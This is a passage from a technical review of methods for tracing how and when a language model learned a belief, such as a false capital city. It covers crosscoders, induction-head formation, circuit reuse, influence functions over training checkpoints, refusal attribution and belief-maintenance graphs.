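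Because of the penalty, plotting the length of a feature's direction against the training step shows the feature forming, strengthening and sometimes fading. Suppose a feature for capital cities has a strength of 3 on the word "Paris", and its direction has a length of 0 at step 500, 0.2 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 10,000. The feature then contributes 0, 0.6 and 3 to the reconstructed activity at those checkpoints. A longer direction at step 500 would add something that isn't in the real activity and would increase the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the direction towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent.

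The shared code makes it hard for an auditor to trace a single belief. Suppose the model has had a feature for capital cities since step 2,000, but the feature only starts to respond to Brannock at step 41,000. The crosscoder can't record this as a change in the feature's strength on "Brannock", because it assigns one strength for all checkpoints. At best it would learn an extra feature, such as "Brannock as a capital", whose direction vector grows after step 41,000. But a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries to cover all of language may have no room for one so specific. Crosscoders are therefore better at showing when a general concept formed than when the model first applied it to a particular town.

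### The histories of features in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and recorded activity at a middle layer. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

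Some features are present in the random starting weights and respond to particular tokens. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and gradually decay. Most other features begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Some appear abruptly and others build up slowly, and they reach their greatest length at very different times.

Much of the early fall in the loss happens before these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the models mostly learn how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and that the loss comes close to the lowest value these statistics alone allow. They therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. An auditor looking for the start of a concept may not find it at the steepest part of the loss curve.

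The features also turn almost at right angles to their earlier directions at around step 1,000, then keep rotating more slowly. A method that matched separate dictionaries by direction would therefore fail while most features are forming. For the same reason, a probe trained on an early checkpoint may not work on a later one.

Once a feature has formed, it is typically present at nearly every later checkpoint. Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which each feature's length was above a threshold, and most features were above it at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, which can appear in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent, because so many of them come from the beginning of training.

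In the large model, features that respond to the preceding token form mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on the wider context mostly form between steps 10,000 and 100,000. It makes sense for induction to come later. To repeat "the cat", the model has to find the earlier "cat" when it reaches the second "the", which it can do only if an earlier layer has marked that "cat" as the word after "the".

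Ge and colleagues also used another language model to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity poorly predicts when a particular feature formed.

To connect the features to a skill, they used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers" and not "desk". At every checkpoint, they estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the correct verb form. Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or the ends of those phrases. Three of these later features took turns as the largest contributor. For this and two other simple tasks, removing a few tens of the top-ranked features was enough to disrupt the model's performance, and keeping only a similar number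 was enough to restore it.

These results come from one family of models, and the tasks are much simpler than recalling a fact. A crosscoder also needs more compute as the number of checkpoints grows, which limits how precisely it can date a feature. In the later part of Ge and colleagues' series, neighbouring checkpoints are more than 10,000 steps apart.

### Measuring when a feature matters

A feature may have a long direction without affecting the task that the auditor cares about. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measure its effect on the model's answers at each checkpoint. They too used agreement between subjects and verbs, with pairs of sentences in which a single word is right or wrong. For each sentence they calculated

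m = log p(wrong word) − log p(right word)

The indirect effect of a feature is the value of m when the feature is set to zero, minus the normal value of m. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" a probability of 0.1 after "The teachers near the desk", so m is about −2.1. Without the feature, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and m is about −0.2. The indirect effect is about 1.9, and the positive sign means the feature helps the model choose the right verb.

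Their new measure, the relative indirect effect or RelIE, shows how a feature's effect is distributed over the checkpoints:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, the RelIE values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A value near 1 means nearly all of the feature's effect occurs at that checkpoint.

RelIE leaves out the size and sign of the effect. A feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others scores 1 there, and a feature that helps early in training but does equal harm later looks evenly shared. Bayazit and colleagues reduce the first problem by focusing on the features with the largest effects. They also estimate the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the effects are causal, although earlier research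 found that such estimates agreed well with real interventions.

They studied three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each, they chose four checkpoints at which accuracy or internal activity had changed markedly, and trained crosscoders on groups of two or three of these checkpoints. In Pythia, accuracy on most agreement tests rose from about chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion. Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form at step 1,000, which is in the middle of this rise, since Pythia processes about two million tokens per step.

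The features that mattered at 1 billion tokens were often tied to particular strings of letters. One responded to "ans" in words such as "vans", and its RelIE fell from 0.53 at 1 billion tokens to 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. By 4 billion tokens, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". A feature for prepositions had almost no effect until the last checkpoint, where its RelIE was 0.99. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing, so a flat line on a graph of test scores doesn't mean that the model is still using the same method.

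Many of the features that were important in BLOOM after 6 billion tokens of training worked in only one language. One of them picked out the main verb in English. Another feature, which mattered at all three checkpoints, responded to relative pronouns such as "who" and "que" in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. By the last checkpoint, the ten most important features for each language overlapped considerably more, especially among languages in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared concerned punctuation.

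Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand from the text that activated them most, which involves some judgement, and they couldn't interpret some of the influential ones. They also used three checkpoints between 1 and 286 billion tokens, so a feature that formed and disappeared between checkpoints would probably go unnoticed.

### Induction circuits that change their members

A skill can also persist while the components responsible for it are replaced. In the preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads across about ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its weights.

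Xu made 2,000 sequences of random tokens to recognise induction heads. Each contains a pair, A and B, then some filler, then A again. An induction head at the second A should attend to the earlier B, which is the token to copy. Xu divided each head's attention to that position by its average attention to other positions, and counted the head as part of the circuit if the ratio was at least 50.

Two of the three final heads in Pythia passed this test by 6 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and two of the three in OLMo passed it by 10 billion of about 3 trillion. The circuit may therefore have been nearly complete within the first 2 per cent of training, but these counts include only the heads that survived, so they miss any that were important early on and later stopped being so.

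Xu therefore tested every head again at every checkpoint. The first and final circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads. Their Jaccard overlap (the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. With stricter or looser thresholds, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

The same overlap can result from different histories. In OLMo, every original head stayed in the circuit and others joined. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely, with their ratios falling from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. Pythia had both a head that joined late and a strong early head that weakened to the threshold.

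Xu's test measures where a head attends, not what it contributes. Removing groups of heads revealed two kinds of faded head. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and no longer contributed to induction. Others now attended to earlier copies of the same token. Finding the earlier copy is part of induction, and the skill still depended on these heads even though they failed the test. The circuit the model uses may therefore have changed less than the overlap of a third suggests.

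The dates are also less precise than they look. The strongest head in Pythia had a ratio of 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint in the series, at 6.3 billion, so it could have crossed 50 at any point in between. Xu separately checked Pythia at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and found that the highest ratio of any head was already 125. Some induction heads had evidently formed well before the main series' date of 6 billion tokens.

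These dates seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found that most induction features formed only after step 10,000, or about 21 billion tokens. But they studied a larger Pythia model and looked at features in a middle layer instead of attention heads. A few heads may be enough for the basic skill, while hundreds of features that use it develop later. The date an auditor finds therefore depends on what they test, as it does with facts.

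### Circuits that are not specific to one skill

For other skills, researchers don't know beforehand what kind of head to look for, so they have to find the important components by intervening on the model or estimating the effects of doing so. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. They looked at attention heads and MLP blocks, the other main part of each layer, which processes each token separately.

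Researchers compared each task's examples with altered versions that have a different answer. For each example, they used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the answer, and took the top 10 per cent of components as the circuit, although they also tried other sizes. They then looked for components that appear in the circuits of nearly all the task's examples. The reuse rate is the average share of a circuit made up of these common components. If a circuit has 20 components and 12 are common, the reuse rate for that example is 60 per cent.

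Applying the method to checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B shows how reuse changed during training. A component counted as common if it appeared in at least 95 per cent of the circuits. By this measure, reuse peaked at about 50 to 60 per cent within the first 76 billion tokens. Later in the first stage of pretraining, which lasts about 4 trillion tokens, it fell to between 7 and 22 per cent for addition and between 30 and 50 per cent for the colour task. For logic, no common components remained at 399 billion tokens. Most of the decline happened between the 76 billion and 399 billion token checkpoints. A circuit that an auditor finds from one example at the end of this stage may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles another example.

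Li and Subramani also tested whether the model needed the common components:

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

The random set has the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Without this comparison, any large circuit would look important because removing that many components damages the model.

For most of pretraining, this test's results were almost impossible to interpret, because the model was close to guessing on several tasks and had little accuracy to lose. This changed in midtraining, when the model trained on a further 51 billion tokens of selected text. Accuracy rose from 10 to 95 per cent on the colour task and from 25 to 58 per cent on the easier science questions. On the colour task, accuracy fell to 0 when the circuit was removed and to 30 per cent when random components were removed, which gives a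 necessity of about 0.32. On the science questions, both removals reduced accuracy to about 25 per cent, so there was no sign that the model depended on that circuit in particular.

A circuit that is necessary for a task may not be specific to it. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the circuit for addition reduced accuracy on addition by 99 per cent, but removing the circuits for the other tasks reduced it by the same amount on average. The circuits consisted largely of the same components, especially MLP blocks. The Gemma 2 models were a partial exception. In one of them, removing the circuit for the colour task reduced accuracy on that task by 68 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the other tasks' circuits.

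A revised version of the study extends the analysis to individual neurons, the small units inside an MLP block. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, and removing one damaged its own task far more than the others. But few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders gave much the same result as neurons. To check whether setting components to zero had distorted the results, Li and Subramani replaced each component's activity with its average instead. For whole components, the resulting accuracy losses correlated at 0.97 with the original ones.

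An auditor of the Brannock error therefore has to choose between two imperfect graphs. A graph of when certain heads and MLP blocks became important could be stable across different questions about Veldria, but it might describe equally well how the model learned to answer arithmetic questions. A graph of neurons or features is more likely to be about the error itself, but it might not apply to a reworded question. Neither version of the study tested a single stored fact, so it is unclear which problem would be worse.

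### Working back from the current mechanism

These changes matter most to an auditor who wants to know where the current mechanism came from. If the circuit later changed as OLMoE's induction circuit did, the components that first produced the answer "Brannock" would no longer produce it. The natural approach of finding the first checkpoint that gives this answer, identifying the components responsible, and looking for the training text that shaped them would then explain only the earlier mechanism.

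Starting with the finished model is safer. The auditor would first ablate components to find which ones now produce "Brannock", asking about the capital in many different ways and comparing the damage to those answers with the damage to answers about other countries. They would then measure how much each of these components contributed at every earlier checkpoint. A component may exist long before it affects this answer, so the date it began to contribute is more relevant than the date it formed.

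Working backwards misses components that have dropped out, as Xu's first analysis did. The auditor should therefore also search each checkpoint from scratch. If one group of heads produced "Brannock" from step 41,000 and a different group took over at step 90,000, there are two events to explain, but a graph of the model's answers would show only the first.

The earlier group may still have helped cause the later one. If the model already answered "Brannock", text that repeated the error would have produced a smaller loss, which could have affected what the later heads learned. A record of which components were active at which checkpoint can't show whether this happened, but the auditor could test it by disabling the earlier group at step 41,000, continuing training on the same data, and checking whether the later group still forms. If it does, the travel blog in the batch at step 40,312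 may explain why the model first gave the wrong answer, but not why it still does.

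## Can the timeline of learning be tied to the data that caused it?

Crosscoders and circuit studies can show when a mechanism forms during training, and influence functions can rank training documents by their estimated effect on the model. A few recent studies combine these methods by finding the period in which a component forms, then scoring the training text from that period by its effect on the component. This is the closest thing to a chain of learning events for knowledge held in a model's weights.

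### Tracing one attention head to its data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to single attention heads in the four smallest Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 160 million weights. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads. A previous-token head attends to the token directly before the current one, and induction heads depend on the information it passes on. For an induction head, the method works as follows:

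1. Choose the head. The researchers generate random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens and repeat each one. A head's induction score is the average share of attention that it gives, from the second copy, to the token it should copy from the first. The researchers take the head with the highest score.
2. Find the window in which the head appears. The score stays near 0.1 early in training, then climbs steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the smallest model, this happens between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to capture the climb, so the researchers trained the models again and saved them more often.
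3. Define a measure, f, of how well the head does its job. For an induction head, f is how much the head's output directly raises the model's score for the token it should copy.
4. Calculate the influence of every training sample in the window on f.

The last step uses the usual influence formula, with f in place of the test loss. The two gradients and H cover only the chosen head's weights. Unlike the test loss, f increases as the head improves, so a positive score now identifies a sample that strengthens the head.

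An attention head has four groups of weights. The query and key weights determine where it attends, and the value and output weights determine what it passes on. Chen and colleagues treat the query and key weights as one block, because attention depends on the two together, and the value and output weights as separate blocks. They then add the three blocks' influence scores. For previous-token heads, they use only the query and key weights, and f is the average attention to the preceding token. When they measured induction heads by attention alone, the samples they selected had a weaker effect in retraining.

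Restricting the formula to one head makes H much smaller and leaves out effects on unrelated parts of the model. It also leaves out indirect effects. For example, a document might help an induction head mainly by strengthening the previous-token head that supplies its input, and this would not show up in the induction head's own weights.

### What happened when the data changed

For the smallest model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 samples in the window. They then retrained each model in two ways. In the deletion runs, they ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring samples. In the repetition runs, they inserted extra copies of those samples at a chosen step. Everything else, including the seeds and the order of the data, stayed the same. The altered samples made up at most 10 per cent of the window, except in the repetition run for induction heads in the largest model, which used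 about 12 per cent.

Deletion delayed or suppressed the heads, and repetition made them appear sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. This held for both kinds of head and all four model sizes.

Repeated phrases help induction heads form, so the method might only have found repetitive text. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a stricter control from samples that matched the selected ones in repeated phrases, subject area and randomness. The selected samples still had the largest effect. The researchers also removed the head at successive checkpoints and measured how much the model's score for the correct token fell. The results fell in the same order as they had for the attention score, so the interventions had changed what the head contributed as well as where it attended.

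In the smallest model, ten per cent of the window was still 100,000 samples, or roughly 200 million tokens. As with the bad career advice, success with such a large group doesn't validate the ranking of individual documents.

The highest-scoring samples were highly repetitive. They included XML files with long strings of encoded data under similar labels, LaTeX documents, computer code, database records and a meaningless four-letter string repeated over and over. A developer cleaning a dataset would probably throw much of this away. In the larger models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, the top samples repeated more abstract patterns, such as tables of months and values or lists of search phrases built on one template. The researchers didn't retrain the larger models, so the causal evidence covers only the small ones.

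Chen and colleagues tested their interpretation of the samples by making new text with the same structure. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the smallest model to another language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate examples of them. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10 to 16 per cent across the four models. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on that model's own top samples raised it only to 0.521. The repetition in the original documents therefore matters more than their wording.

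### A cause of timing more than of existence

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted the influential samples, repeated them or left them alone, though the samples did affect when the head formed. Chen and colleagues describe the deleted samples as necessary for the head's development, which is too strong, because the head still formed without them.

The distribution of influence helps to explain this. Among samples with positive scores, the top 10 per cent held up to half of the total influence in the smallest model, leaving at least half spread across the other 90 per cent. Copying an earlier pattern lowers the loss on almost any kind of text, so nearly every batch pushes the weights a little in the same direction. The induction score still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window.

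Chen and colleagues also tested whether the head depended on particular samples arriving at the critical moment. They replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in the window. The replacements worked about equally well, and all of them worked better than random samples. They conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation, which repetitive text speeds up. They add that influential samples are spread evenly through the window, but this is weaker evidence because an even spread is expected when the training text is in random order.

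The deletions covered only a tenth of the samples in one window, so they don't show what would happen if a developer removed repetitive text from the whole corpus. It is also unclear how far the result extends to facts. A model can learn to copy from almost any document, but it can learn that Brannock is the capital of Veldria only from documents about Veldria. If the auditor deleted the influential documents about Brannock, the model might never acquire the belief, or it might acquire it later from other sources. In the second case, an auditor who stopped testing at the end of the window would mistake the delay for prevention.

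### From one head to a skill

Chen and colleagues found that the samples that influence different induction heads overlap considerably. Samples chosen for one head scored about ten times higher on other induction heads than on heads with different functions, and deleting or repeating them changed the other induction heads too. A trace of one head may therefore help an auditor find the data behind a mechanism, even though the heads that carry it out can change during training.

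In one experiment on the largest model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. Someone who monitored only that one head would have concluded that the change in the data had damaged the skill, when the others had at least partly compensated.

The researchers also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text. Their score is the loss on a token about 500 places into a passage minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens, so losses of 3 and 5 give a score of −2. A more negative score means the model makes better use of the context. In-context learning improved when repetition strengthened the induction heads and worsened when deletion weakened them.

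Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment shows that the data affected both, but repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other components. They acknowledge that such hidden factors remain possible. A more direct test would be to disable the induction heads in the model trained on extra repetitive text and check whether the improvement disappears.

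### Why influence can peak or change sign

Chen and colleagues ask which samples build a head during one window. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, ask how the influence of the same example changes over the whole of training. They use a measure called the Bayesian influence function:

influence of i on j = −Cov( loss on i, loss on j )

The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint, generated by the same sort of random process used to compute the susceptibilities behind the "rainbow serpent" maps. If the copies that do better on example i also tend to do better on example j, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. Giving i more weight would then lower the loss on j, so i helps the model learn j. This formula works at any checkpoint because, unlike the standard one, it doesn't need H or assume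 that training has reached a minimum.

The prediction that influence can peak comes from a theory in which learning moves between distinct solutions. The theory treats the model as a cloud of possible weights, concentrated where they fit the data well without being too complex. As the amount of data grows, the cloud can shift from a simple solution U to a more complex solution V. During the shift, part of the cloud is in each, and the covariance gains an extra term:

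(share in U) × (share in V) × (change in loss on i) × (change in loss on j)

Suppose moving from U to V lowers the loss on the travel blog by 2 and the loss on the answer "Brannock" by 1. When the cloud is evenly split between the two solutions, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. When 95 per cent of the cloud is in one solution, the term is only about 0.1. The blog's influence on the answer therefore peaks in the middle of the transition. If V instead raised the loss on "Brannock" by 1, the term would be −0.5 at the even split, and the blog could switch from making the answer more likely to making it less likely. The influence can also change sign because the two examples are related differently in U than in V.

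Real training follows a single set of weights rather than a cloud of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap between the theory and ordinary training, so the prediction needs experimental support.

### Dogs, cats and sparrows

Their clearest test uses a tiny network that learns the features of eight living things. The data forms a hierarchy, with plants and animals at the top, then mammals and birds among the animals, and individual species such as dogs and cats at the bottom. The network learns these distinctions from top to bottom.

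While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, the "dog" example helps it learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, "dog" hinders "sparrow". "Dog" helps it learn "cat" for longer, and becomes a hindrance when the network begins to tell the two apart. In each case, the harm peaks when the network's internal activity for the two examples starts to diverge.

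Lee and colleagues checked this by training the network again without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training. The resulting curves had a similar shape to the influence estimates. However, Lee and colleagues had chosen the settings that gave the best match with retraining, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. They also derived the pattern mathematically for this network, without using those settings.

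A second experiment tested timing by removing "dog" for only 100 epochs, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to the learning of "cat", while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The same example could therefore help or harm the same skill, depending on when the network trained on it.

### The evidence from language models

Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the text and averaged the influence between groups for the Pythia model with 14 million weights. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, then began to hinder each other as the model learned to distinguish them. The influence among induction tokens grew from around step 128, peaked at around step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research on Pythia's induction circuit had found a similar rise and fall.

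The public checkpoints were again too sparse to show the transition in detail, so the researchers trained their own version of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. As the induction heads formed, influence rose sharply among the repeated tokens but stayed low among the others. The heads' induction scores began to rise slightly earlier, so in this case the influence curve could confirm the transition but not predict it.

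These results are correlations, but Lee and colleagues also changed the training of another small model, with three million parameters. They gave induction tokens four times the usual weight in the loss for 500 steps, starting at different points in different runs. In the normal run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Extra weight before about step 2,000 delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and between 2,000 and 2,500 it made little difference to when they formed. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the timing of the extra weight explains the differences between them, though other initial parameters might shift the step numbers.

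This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that influential samples from any part of the window work equally well. However, they moved samples from different periods into the same hundred steps, while Lee and colleagues emphasised the same kind of token at different steps. Both results can be true if a sample's value depends little on its position in the original data but heavily on the state of the model when it trains on the sample.

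### Why one ranking at the end can mislead

An auditor who calculates influence only at the final checkpoint learns how an example would affect the finished model. In the toy network, the auditor would miss the period when "dog" helped "sparrow", which is part of how the network learned about sparrows. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a related pattern, though not for any particular skill. The examples that do most to move a model towards its final weights differ between stages of pretraining.

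Adding up influence over the whole run, as methods such as SOURCE do, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the travel blog lowers the loss on "Brannock" by 0.3 early in training, when the model is learning that Brannock is a place in Veldria, and raises it by 0.3 later, when the model is learning to distinguish capitals from other towns. The total is zero, which may be a fair estimate of the blog's overall effect, but a display of totals would rank the blog alongside documents that never had any effect. Lee and colleagues say such cancellation is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

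A better display would plot the influence of each document or group of documents on the same time axis as the test of the belief. It would have to show whether the influence is positive or negative, because absolute values would hide the change from help to harm.

### Behaviour without a known circuit

Chen and colleagues could define f because researchers already know what an induction head does. For most behaviour, nobody has identified the circuit. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, get round this by tracing data to a simple approximation of the behaviour. Their example is refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. They chose 75 features from a sparse autoencoder and used them to predict how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I can't":

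W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X is a table with a row for each prompt and a column for the strength of each feature. Y lists the log probability of "I can't" for each prompt. W has one number per feature, which is positive if the feature predicts refusal and negative if it predicts compliance, and λ keeps these numbers from becoming too large. The paper calls this list of numbers a symbolic policy.

The method traces a fine-tuning example by updating the model on it for one step and estimating how W changes. The update can change W by altering the features that a prompt activates (X) or the probability of refusal (Y). For a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, examples of refusals and examples of harmless answers altered X by about the same amount. The refusals altered Y more, which explains their larger effect on W for that feature.

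The method can also expose side effects. One of the 200 examples was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as one would hope, but it also pushed the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and a feature for copyright requests towards compliance. An ordinary influence score would combine these effects into one number.

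The approximation is rough, however. It was 64 to 70 per cent accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse. On the set that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, it scored 69.6 per cent, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0 per cent. A training example could therefore affect refusal in ways that W doesn't capture.

Habibi and colleagues used the results to flag examples with mainly unintended effects, and a human reviewer decided which ones to remove. After fine-tuning on the rest, the model handled 84.0 per cent of 200 test prompts correctly, compared with 79.5 per cent after fine-tuning on all the examples and 80.0 per cent when the flagged examples were removed automatically. The original model had scored 85.0 per cent, although it refused far fewer of the harmful prompts. Habibi and colleagues ran each version only once and did not test removing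 examples at random, so the improvement may not be due to the method.

The method adds little about timing so far. It simulates one training step from the model as it was before fine-tuning, so it shows what each example would do at the start rather than what it did during the run. Repeating the calculation at successive checkpoints could show when an example began to affect the wrong feature, but the features themselves might have changed by then.

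### Building a trace for Brannock

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for an auditor who has the training data, its order and the checkpoints:

1. Work back from the components that now produce "Brannock", and search the earlier checkpoints for any that have dropped out.
2. Mark every window in which the contribution or the answer changes. Restart training from the checkpoint before each window and save the model more often.
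3. Define f as the amount by which the components favour "Brannock" over "Maren", averaged over many ways of asking about the capital. Score all the text in the window by its influence on f through the weights of those components.
4. Take the highest-scoring documents, add their copies and paraphrases, and follow the influence of the group across checkpoints, with its sign.
5. Restart from the checkpoint before the window without the group. Compare the result with runs that omit a random group and a group of similar documents about Veldria. Use several seeds.
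6. Continue these runs well beyond the window, to find out whether the belief never appears or only appears later.

The fourth step involves choosing how large a piece of text to score. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on toxic language in which removing the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Many of the scores reflected common function words or odd tokens in harmless text. When the experimenters adjusted for this and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2 per cent of the tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. For Brannock, the relevant piece may be one sentence in a long travel blog, and removing the whole blog would also remove whatever it correctly taught the model about Veldria.

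Matlin and colleagues also warn against treating a successful intervention as proof of the explanation behind it. Suppose the auditor removes a group of news reports because they place ministers in Brannock, and the retrained model answers "Maren". The reports contributed to the belief, but they may have done so because they often mention Brannock and Veldria together. The auditor could separate these explanations by keeping the reports and moving only the press conferences to another town.

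The computing time depends mainly on the length of the windows and the number of retraining runs. On A100 graphics processors, Chen and colleagues' tracing took 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia model, 47.3 for the one with 160 million weights and 384 for OLMo 2 7B. The window for the smallest model covered less than 1 per cent of its training. If computing time grows in proportion to the text, scoring that model's whole run would take around 1,700 GPU-hours. A short window is enough for an induction head, which forms quickly, but it may not cover a fact that the model learns from two hundred scattered exposures.

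The Bayesian influence function needs no initial estimate of H, but each query takes more computation, so it suits a few examples at many checkpoints. It would make sense to search the text with the head-specific formula, then use the Bayesian one to follow the resulting shortlist through training. For a big model, retraining is likely to remain the step that takes the most computation. Chen and colleagues say they stopped at 160 million weights because retraining takes so much of it.

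None of these papers offers a tool that performs every step. Chen and colleagues come closest, since they locate a component, date it, rank the text and retrain the model. But they show this only for two well-understood kinds of attention head, and they present the results as separate graphs and text samples. An auditor would have to combine their method with a display of influence over time and a search for copies, then show that the combination works for a single false fact.

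## What can be traced when beliefs are stored in an explicit graph?

When "Brannock" is stored in a model's weights, finding its source takes gradients, checkpoints and repeated training. If an assistant instead writes what it learns to a database and records where each entry came from, an auditor may only have to follow the arrows in the resulting graph. How much this reveals depends on what the arrows mean. An arrow in a conventional program's graph usually stands for an inference the program carried out, but with a language model it may only mean that the model had a page in its input when it wrote the entry.

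### Beliefs stored with their justifications

Truth maintenance systems, which date back to work by Jon Doyle in 1979, store beliefs in an explicit graph that links each belief to its justifications. A justification is a set of entries from which the program derived the belief. The belief stands as long as the system accepts every entry in at least one of its justifications.

Suppose the assistant's database has six entries about Veldria, and the auditor withdraws first the travel blog and then a news report:

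| Entry | Justification | After withdrawing Blog | After withdrawing Blog and Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog: a travel blog calls Brannock the capital | Observation | Falls | Falls |
| Report: a news report has parliament meeting in Brannock | Observation | Stays | Falls |
| Rule: embassies are in the capital | Set by the developer | Stays | Stays |
| Capital: Brannock is the capital | Blog, or Report | Stays | Falls |
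| Embassies: Veldria's foreign embassies are in Brannock | Capital and Rule together | Stays | Falls |
| Parliament: Veldria has a parliament | Report | Stays | Falls |

Withdrawing the blog changes nothing else, because "Capital" has a second justification and "Embassies" rests on "Capital". If the report is withdrawn too, the system no longer holds "Capital", "Embassies" or "Parliament", even though "Parliament" is true and the auditor did not dispute it. Beliefs removed this way become unknown, not false, so the system doesn't conclude that Brannock is not the capital.

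The outcome also depends on how the program grouped the evidence. If deriving "Capital" had required both the blog and the report, they would have formed a single justification, and withdrawing the blog alone would have removed "Capital" and "Embassies".

One justification is as good as ten in such a system, so a careless blog counts for as much as an official gazette. Falkenhainer (2013), in *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System*, describes a design from the 1980s that uses degrees of belief instead. Each entry has two numbers between 0 and 1, the support for it and the support against it. If one source gives (a, b) and another gives (c, d), the system combines them by Dempster's rule:

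support for = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c) / (1 − ad − bc)

support against = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d) / (1 − ad − bc)

Suppose the blog gives "Capital" (0.5, 0) and the report gives it (0.6, 0). The combined support is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the auditor withdraws the blog, the system has to remove exactly what the blog contributed, so Falkenhainer requires a reversible rule. Support for "Capital" drops to 0.6. If being the capital supports having the embassies with a strength of 0.9, support for "Embassies" drops from 0.72 to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.7 for counting an entry as true, both become unknown, whereas in the table they stayed. If the auditor instead keeps both sources and adds a government website that gives (0, 0.9), "Capital" has about 0.29 for and 0.64 against.

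Degrees of belief make loops a problem. If B supports C, C supports D, and D supports B, then some of the evidence for B came from B itself, and adding it again makes B look better supported than it is. Falkenhainer's system rejects such a loop and signals an error. An assistant that reads the web could form a loop that no program would detect, because part of it would lie outside the graph. For example, the assistant might tell a user that Brannock is the capital, the user might repeat this on a forum, and the assistant might later store the forum post as a second source. If the post adds support of 0.5, "Capital" rises from 0.8 to 0.9 without any new evidence.

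Summaries can cause a milder version of the same error. Falkenhainer notes that if A supports B and B supports C, adding a direct link from A to C raises the belief in C, even though the existing links already implied it. An assistant that stores a page and its own summary of the page could count the page twice as evidence.

### Entities, activities and agents

Different programs can exchange such histories in a common format called PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. As Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, explain, a PROV graph has three main kinds of node:

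- Entities are things such as documents, databases and beliefs.
- Activities take place over a period of time and use or produce entities. Reading a page or drawing an inference is an activity.
- Agents are the people, programs or machines responsible for the activities or entities.

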